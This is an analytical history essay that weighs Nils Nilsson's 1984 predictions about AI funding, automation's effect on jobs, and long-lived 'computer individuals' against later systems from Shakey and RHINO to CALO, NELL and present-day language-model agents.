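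Some researchers had worried about a decline before it came. At the 1984 AAAI conference, Drew McDermott chaired a panel on whether the field could avoid a dark age, and warned of an "AI Winter" if researchers didn't restrain themselves and educate the public. Between 1987 and 1989 DARPA cut its budget for basic AI and Strategic Computing research by about a third, from $47 million to $31 million. Several AI companies closed, and some large computer firms ended their AI research. By 1996 AAAI had between 4,000 and 5,000 members, less than a third of its peak, and by the late 1990s its conference was roughly the size it had been in 1983, or smaller. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalled that in 1993–95 people were still worried about a winter and that researchers had to explain again what the field was for.

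Molecular genetics fared better than AI. In 1990 the United States launched the Human Genome Project, which planned to spend $3 billion over fifteen years, and in June 2000 the project's leaders announced a draft of the human genome at the White House. Nilsson was right about molecular genetics but wrong about AI, which didn't predominate at the end of 2000 by any measure of money, public attention or scientific prestige.

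Nilsson's expectation that funding would continue was more accurate. The AI winter hurt companies that sold AI more than it hurt research laboratories. A funding cut of a third in two years was serious, but DARPA raised Carnegie Mellon's budget for speech and autonomous vehicles during the same period. In Britain, where a critical official report had badly damaged AI research in the 1970s, the government responded to the Japanese project with the Alvey programme. Its planners recommended £350 million for computing research over five years, in a report that the programme's director, Brian Oakley, called "paradise regained" for AI researchers.

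### Work without workers

Nilsson's forecast about jobs was much bolder than anything in the Washington address. In his contribution to *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, 1983), he expected machines to be able to do all, or very nearly all, of the world's work "within the next 50 years or so". In the 1984 article, written for a wider audience, he argued that machines would come to do most work more cheaply than people can, and would also do any new jobs that economic growth created. Labour's share of income would therefore shrink, and wages would no longer be a workable way to distribute most of what the economy produces. He concluded that society should separate income from jobs. He disliked schemes that create unnecessary work, because they give income only to people who spend their time doing it.

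Some other contributors to the Austrian workshop expected less disruption, at least at first. Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University thought that intelligent machines would create more jobs than they destroyed, and saw no serious problem in the near future. Roger Schank and Stephen Slade of Yale didn't expect much unemployment within ten years, because AI programs would be expensive and too few people were trained to write them. Margaret Boden of Sussex, whose view was closer to Nilsson's, expected AI to destroy many factory and office jobs and thought it unclear whether enough new ones would appear.

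Nilsson took the opposing economic argument from Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who had also won the Nobel prize in economics. Simon's model describes what it costs to produce one unit of goods:

wage × labour + (1 + interest) × capital = 1.

If producing a unit takes 0.5 of labour and 0.4 of capital, and interest is 5%, capital costs 1.05 × 0.4 = 0.42. That leaves 0.58 for labour, so the wage is 0.58/0.5 = 1.16. If automation halves the labour needed, the same 0.58 pays for 0.25 of labour and the wage doubles to 2.32, so on this account workers gain from automation.

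Nilsson objected that the equation doesn't determine who gets the benefit. If the wage stays at 1.16, labour receives only 0.25 × 1.16 = 0.29. The remaining 0.71 goes to capital, and interest rises to 77.5% (0.71/0.4 = 1.775). Labour's share of income halves, from 58% to 29%.

The arithmetic is right in both cases, and the disagreement is about what stays fixed. Simon could reply that a return of 77.5% would lead investors to build more factories and compete for workers until interest fell and wages rose. This holds as long as the new factories need people. If investors can buy machines that run without workers, there is no labour shortage to push wages up, and Nilsson's version becomes more plausible.

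The record up to 2001 favoured Simon. Official figures show US employment rising from 105 million in 1984 to 137 million in 2000, while unemployment fell from 7.5% to 4%. In 2000, labour's share of income in American business was close to its post-war average of about 64%. By 2010 it had fallen below 58%. Nilsson had predicted a fall, though economists disagree about how much of this one automation caused.

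Nilsson cited an estimate by the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin that by about 2000 automation would save some 10% of the labour needed to produce the same goods without it, which is different from 10% unemployment. Between 1984 and 2000 American output rose by about 70% and employment by about 30%, so output per worker rose by roughly 30%, and producing the same goods took nearly a quarter less labour. This saving, from all causes, was more than twice their estimate, but employment still grew because people bought so much more. Nilsson also cited an Austrian study which suggested that unemployment there might reach 10% by 1990 if automation spread quickly and working hours stayed the same. The actual rate was 5.4% on Austria's own count and lower on the international definition. However, many Austrian industries had shortened the working week by then, so the study's conditions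 didn't fully hold.

Decades later, Nilsson had not changed his mind about automation and jobs. In *The Future of Work*, he acknowledged the standard reply that automation had always created more jobs than it destroyed, but argued that "this time really is different" because machines could do many of the new jobs as well. He suggested a negative income tax, shorter working weeks and giving every citizen shares in the companies that owned the machines, but he didn't think anyone had found a good answer yet.

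### The readers reply

*Letters to the Editor* (Kornell, Park, Dungan and colleagues, 1985) contains five responses to the 1984 article and Nilsson's answers. David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that after fifty years of automation many more people had jobs than in the 1930s, and predicted that employment and unemployment would both continue. This was the best forecast anyone made for 2001. Drager also asked how often factory workers had been allowed to vote on automation. Nilsson answered that workers ought to have three options: automate and lose both job and income, keep the dull job, or automate and use the extra output to pay everyone an income. He called a vote without the third option "a rigged election".

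Joop Schopman of Utrecht had already raised the main difficulty with that option. A government would have to tax the owners of automated factories to pay for it, and Schopman expected them to leave for countries with lower taxes. Only an international agreement could prevent this. Nilsson replied, correctly, that Schopman had offered no solution, but he did not answer the objection.

Christopher Dungan of the University of South Florida worried about pollution and scarce minerals, and suspected that people with more leisure would mostly watch television. Nilsson agreed that the environmental problems were as serious as the ones he had written about, but didn't want to tell people how to spend their time. He restated his view that unemployment wasn't a problem in itself, and that people would welcome it if they had an income and something rewarding to do. He fully agreed with Jim Kornell,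 who hoped that expert systems would bring specialist medical knowledge to countries such as Kenya.

Robert Park of Ohio objected to the only claim in the article that gave a timeframe. Nilsson had written that many AI scientists expected machines to match people's mental powers and then overtake them, "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty". Park's friends thought these scientists had been watching too much television. Park doubted that a machine would ever learn a language just by listening and observing, as small children do, or carry out original AI research. Nilsson said he wouldn't want to bet that such limits would last.

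No such machine existed by 2004, twenty years after 1984. Nilsson allowed a generation or two for the full effect on jobs, so healthy employment in 2001 doesn't refute him either. As of 2026, the later date of 2034 looks realistic for mental work. Programs now learn languages from examples, though from far more than any child hears. They also do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, but they are still worse than good researchers at judging which results matter. Machines for physical work are further behind.

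## The proposal for computer individuals that are never switched off

Most AI programs of the early 1980s ran for one problem at a time. MYCIN, for example, could not use anything it had worked out about one patient when advising on the next. Nilsson wanted his colleagues to build a "computer individual" instead, a program with "a continuing existence in time".

Nilsson used "never turned off" to mean continuity like that of an airline reservation system, which keeps its bookings while technicians repair and replace the machines. He wasn't asking for a program that resists shutdown, so his proposal doesn't conflict with Microsoft's 2026 draft code of conduct, which requires the company's AI models to accept being stopped.

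### What the program would have to do

A program that runs continuously has to know which facts its conclusions depend on, so that it can revise them when those facts change. Suppose an office assistant program has stored the fact that Mary works in room 12 and has concluded that her post goes to the east wing. When Mary moves, the program must replace the stored fact and find the conclusions it drew from the old one. Jon Doyle had devised a method for this in the 1970s, which stores each conclusion together with the sentences that support it. A program that starts afresh every morning does not need this method, because somebody gives it an up-to-date description of the world each time.

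The program would also need a changing model of its user. It could interpret a request to "book the usual room" only if it can identify who is asking and has a record of what that person booked before. Extended dialogue in natural language requires the same kind of model, because a remark may refer to something the user said last week. Most language programs of 1983 answered single questions about a database.

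Nilsson's best example of learning with a finite memory came from the robot Shakey. Kuipers and colleagues explain that when its planner, STRIPS, had found a plan, Shakey's software could generalise it by replacing the constants with variables. A plan for going through door d1 and pushing box o1 into room r2 became a plan for going through any suitable door and pushing any box into the room beyond. STRIPS could then use the plan as a single new operator, alongside the actions its programmers had supplied. Shakey probably travelled less than a kilometre in total, and Nilsson pointed out that although it learned new operators in this way, it never ran long enough to have to decide which ones to keep.

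The decision matters because each stored operator adds to the planner's search. A planner that has five operators and tries every sequence of four steps examines 5⁴ = 625 sequences. If it learns twenty more operators, it must examine 25⁴ = 390,625. If the new operators shorten the plan to two steps, the number falls back to 25² = 625, so the twenty additions have to halve the length of the plan just to keep the search from growing. STRIPS searched more selectively, but it faced the same trade-off between more operators and shorter plans.

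In 1988 Steven Minton of Carnegie Mellon University turned the trade-off into a test for forgetting. The value of a learned rule, per problem, is

(average time saved × how often the rule applies) − average time spent checking whether it applies.

A rule that saves 10 seconds on one problem in 50, but takes 0.3 seconds to check on every problem, has a net value of 10 × 0.02 − 0.3 = −0.1 seconds per problem, so the program should drop it. A program can estimate how often a rule applies only after many problems, so a long life helps with the difficulty it creates. But Minton got his result from batches of test problems, without anything like a computer individual. Nilsson's project would have forced researchers to address the question, but they could evidently do so with less effort.

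### A project with no application

Nilsson recommended the project but said it might fail. He compared the situation to nuclear physics in the 1930s. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine", and nine years later Enrico Fermi's group started the first reactor. Controlled fusion, which physicists have pursued since the 1950s, would have been a less hopeful comparison.

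Nilsson also argued that people should not justify general-purpose robots by any single application, because a special-purpose machine will nearly always be cheaper for one job, such as welding car doors. A general-purpose robot recovers its cost over many jobs, including some its designers never thought of.

SRI knew that a research test bed was awkward to explain to a sponsor. Its 1965 proposal for what became Shakey offered automata for "reconnaissance applications", but according to Kuipers and colleagues the real motive was a test bed combining all the branches of AI. DARPA later moved its funding to expert systems and speech. Nilsson openly proposed the computer individual as another such test bed.

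Nilsson's argument is good, and the history of the general-purpose computer supports it. But it gives a sponsor no way to tell slow progress from none. The first robot that millions of households bought, the Roomba of 2002, also does only one job, vacuuming floors. Rodney Brooks of MIT, a founder of the company that makes it, had by then argued for more than fifteen years that robots like Shakey were the wrong place to start.

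### Robots without a central model

Shakey sensed the world, built a model of it, made a plan inside the model and then acted. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, complained that robots of this type were "excruciatingly slow", even though they used the most powerful computers available and worked in rooms prepared for them. Shakey's surroundings changed only when a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, perhaps once in a run of many hours. Researchers had assumed they could solve the static case first and extend it later, but Brooks noted that none of these early systems got that far.

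Brooks had set out his alternative a year earlier in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and complete, and that a robot needs only to sense it often enough and in the right way. He therefore built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors, and called the design the subsumption architecture. In Allen, his first robot, the bottom layer treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined force. Another layer added a random heading every ten seconds or so. A third detected distant places and steered the robot towards them, while the bottom layer continued to avoid obstacles.

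Herbert, a later robot, wandered into offices and took empty drink cans from desks. Its modules sent each other no messages. One module turned the robot until a can was in front of the arm. The arm began to search when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped, and the hand closed when anything broke an infrared beam between its fingers. As a result, a person could hold out a can and Herbert would take it.

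This was a serious objection to one of Nilsson's requirements. Shakey stored a lot of information that a faster robot could have gathered by looking. But a computer individual also needs information that sensors cannot provide, such as what its user asked for last month, and Brooks's robots had nowhere to store it. One of them, Toto, did build a map of the corridors it followed, using many small modules that each represented a landmark.

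Brooks conceded in 1990 that the two sides were "somewhat complementary", since his had shown simple behaviour in messy surroundings and the other had shown sophisticated reasoning in bare ones. He was less accommodating by 1991, when several groups were putting symbolic reasoning on top of reactive layers. He thought this only slightly extended the limits of the reasoning.

### What existed by 2001

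The museum robot RHINO is a good case for judging between the two. In 1997 it spent six days guiding visitors around the Deutsches Museum in Bonn, where many of the exhibits stood in glass cases. Its cameras and laser could not detect the glass, and its sonar could not do so reliably. Burgard, Cremers and colleagues therefore gave it a map of the invisible obstacles, as they explain in *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* (1999). Such a map helps only if the robot can determine its position precisely.

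The visitors made that difficult. Sometimes more than a hundred surrounded the robot, and some lined up to look like a wall or tried to drive it towards a staircase. RHINO kept a probability for each position it might be in and ignored readings that would have made it less certain. It could track its position even when people corrupted over half of its sensor data. Burgard and colleagues credit this to methods that don't rely on the latest readings alone, a pointed disagreement with Brooks's school. RHINO also planned its tours in GOLOG, a programming language based on logic, so it was close to the mixture that Nilsson favoured.

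RHINO covered 18.6 kilometres in 47 hours and failed to meet six of 2,400 requests. Battery changes caused five of the failures. Its successor, Minerva, worked in a Smithsonian museum in Washington for two weeks in 1998 and covered about 44 kilometres. Minerva learned by trial and error which facial expressions and sounds attracted people.

DERVISH, a Stanford robot, won the office-delivery event at AAAI's 1994 robot competition and was the only entrant to complete the final trial. It kept a list of the places where it might be, with a weight for each. If it detected a corridor on its left and an open door on its right, for example, one junction might get a weight of 0.324 and another 0.003. The robot would plan as though it were at the more likely junction but keep the other on the list, and would plan again if later readings indicated that it was off its route. The list did not record which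 doors the robot had already seen open or closed.

None of these robots learned much about the people it met. The Calendar Apprentice, a calendar program from Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon, learned more about its users. It suggested a place, day and length for each meeting, and learned from the user's corrections when a suggestion was overridden. According to AI Engineer's *personal agents*, a timeline of such programs, the group reported about five user-years of experience in 1994, during which the program learned several thousand rules. Because it trained on recent meetings, it could adapt when someone's habits changed, which addressed the question of what to keep in a small way.

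Kozierok's *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* describes a similar assistant at MIT. Users could hand over more of the work to it as they came to trust it. Scheduling was one of the jobs Nilsson had in mind.

The best candidate for conversation is JUPITER, MIT's telephone weather service. It had a vocabulary of 1,957 words, nearly half of them related to geography. Zue, Seneff and colleagues (2000) report in *JUPITER* that it received more than 30,000 calls in two years, with over 180,000 utterances, or about six per call. Three times a day the program read new forecasts, turned each sentence into a structured record of its meaning and stored the records in a database, so its model of the weather did change continually. It also used earlier parts of a call to interpret later ones. If it had just listed some Californian cities, it favoured an interpretation of the next sentence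 that contained one of them. ISIP's 1998 list of speech systems, *SPEECH RECOGNITION/UNDERSTANDING DEMOS*, gives its accuracy in understanding inexperienced callers as 80%.

Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip in Office 97, reached far more people than any of these. It grew out of a research project whose prototype estimated what a user was trying to do and kept a lasting profile of the user's skills. Microsoft left the profile out of the product. The assistant relied on the user's recent actions instead, so it kept offering the same help. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP, released in 2001.

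| System | Reported use | Continuing existence | Model of world and user | Extended dialogue | Lasting learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHINO | 47 hours over six days; more than 2,000 visitors; success rate 99.75% | Days | Map and position; no individual users | No | Very little |
| Minerva | Two weeks; about 44 km | Days | As RHINO | No | A little, about attracting visitors |
| DERVISH | Won a 1994 competition | Single runs | Position only | No | No |
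| Calendar Apprentice | About five user-years | Yes | User's habits, little else | No | Yes, for meetings |
| JUPITER | Over 30,000 calls in two years; about 80% understanding in 1998 | Yes | Weather; the caller only during the call | Short, on one subject | Only when its developers retrained it |
| Office Assistant | Millions of users; no comparable success rate | No | Recent actions | No | No |

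By 2001, separate projects had met every requirement except extended dialogue, though only in narrow forms, and nobody had combined them. Remote Agent controlled a spacecraft for only a few days.

Dario (2001) doubted that people wanted such an independent machine, because his group had found that they accepted a personal robot less readily when it acted on its own, especially in everyday tasks at home. His article, *Who Wants a Nosy Butler?*, opened a set of short pieces by robot researchers published that autumn.

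Brooks, in the same set, reported that robots now routinely mapped buildings and found faces but couldn't recognise ordinary objects by sight. He wrote that they lived "in a sea of the immediate", with at best a map of where unidentified things were. In his article, Nilsson accepted that many of a robot's actions would be automatic responses to what it perceived. But he thought a robot would be much more flexible if someone could tell it, for instance, not to deliver to the second floor on Tuesdays, and he pointed to recent work that used logic inside Brooks's layered architecture.

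Nilsson had the stronger case here in the old argument with Brooks, because a robot can't discover a rule about Tuesdays by sensing alone. But Brooks was right about the immediate obstacle, since a robot can't apply the rule if it can't tell which object is the parcel. Nilsson reaffirmed his preference for integrated systems in "Reconsiderations" (2005).

### CALO, NELL and present-day agents

The closest project to the one Nilsson had recommended was CALO, an office assistant designed to learn from its user. It began in 2003 at his old institute, SRI. DARPA paid SRI and some two dozen other institutions about $150 million over five years to build it. *An Intelligent Personal Assistant for Task and Time Management* (Myers, Berry and colleagues, 2007) describes a part of CALO that combined planning, probabilistic and symbolic reasoning, and the learning of new procedures. The scheduling component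 was hard to deploy for reasons that a laboratory test would hardly have shown. According to *Deploying a Personalized Time Management Agent* (2006), it had to fit the user's normal way of working and respect her authority and privacy.

CALO is fair evidence for Nilsson's claim that such a project would stimulate research, although $150 million in funding would probably do so whatever the project. SRI spun off a company called Siri from this work, and Apple bought it in 2010. Siri offered a free voice assistant that included much less learning than CALO.

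Mitchell's group took continuity more literally. In January 2010 it started NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which read web pages day and night and added what it learned to a store of beliefs. After 67 days it had about 242,000 beliefs, of which an estimated 74% were correct. One mistake could lead to others. After NELL classified internet cookies as baked goods, it read sentences about deleting cookies and deleting files, and classified files as baked goods too. People had to correct it regularly. NELL ran continuously and kept what it learned, but it held no conversations and had no user to model.

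Robots also became able to operate for longer. Kuipers and colleagues note that by November 2014, three CoBot robots at Carnegie Mellon had together travelled 1,000 kilometres through the university's corridors.

The assistants of 2026 are built on large language models, and they meet the dialogue requirement more fully than anyone in 1983 had reason to expect. Most get their continuity from stored text, since the model's parameters normally stay fixed during use. The surrounding software saves notes and past conversations, and gives the model the relevant ones when the user returns. ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations in this way since April 2025. The assistant's model of its user therefore consists largely of sentences, though in English rather than logic.

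It is harder to say whether such an agent learns from experience. In the spring of 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's office for about a month, with a tool for keeping notes. The shop lost money. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if nearly all the customers were staff, the agent said it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. Its notes didn't reliably change what it did. The shop did better later that year, after Anthropic brought in newer models and gave them better tools and procedures. Those improvements came from the developers, much as JUPITER's had.

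One month in one shop with a model that is now old can't settle the matter, and agents have since become far more capable at long tasks. They can also store skills as well as facts. Voyager, a 2023 program that played the video game Minecraft, saved each routine that worked as code and retrieved it for similar tasks. Shakey did something very close to this with its generalised plans. Disk space for such a store costs almost nothing. The main limit is now how much text a model can take in at each step, so software has to select which notes to include, and a poor selection will leave out something important.
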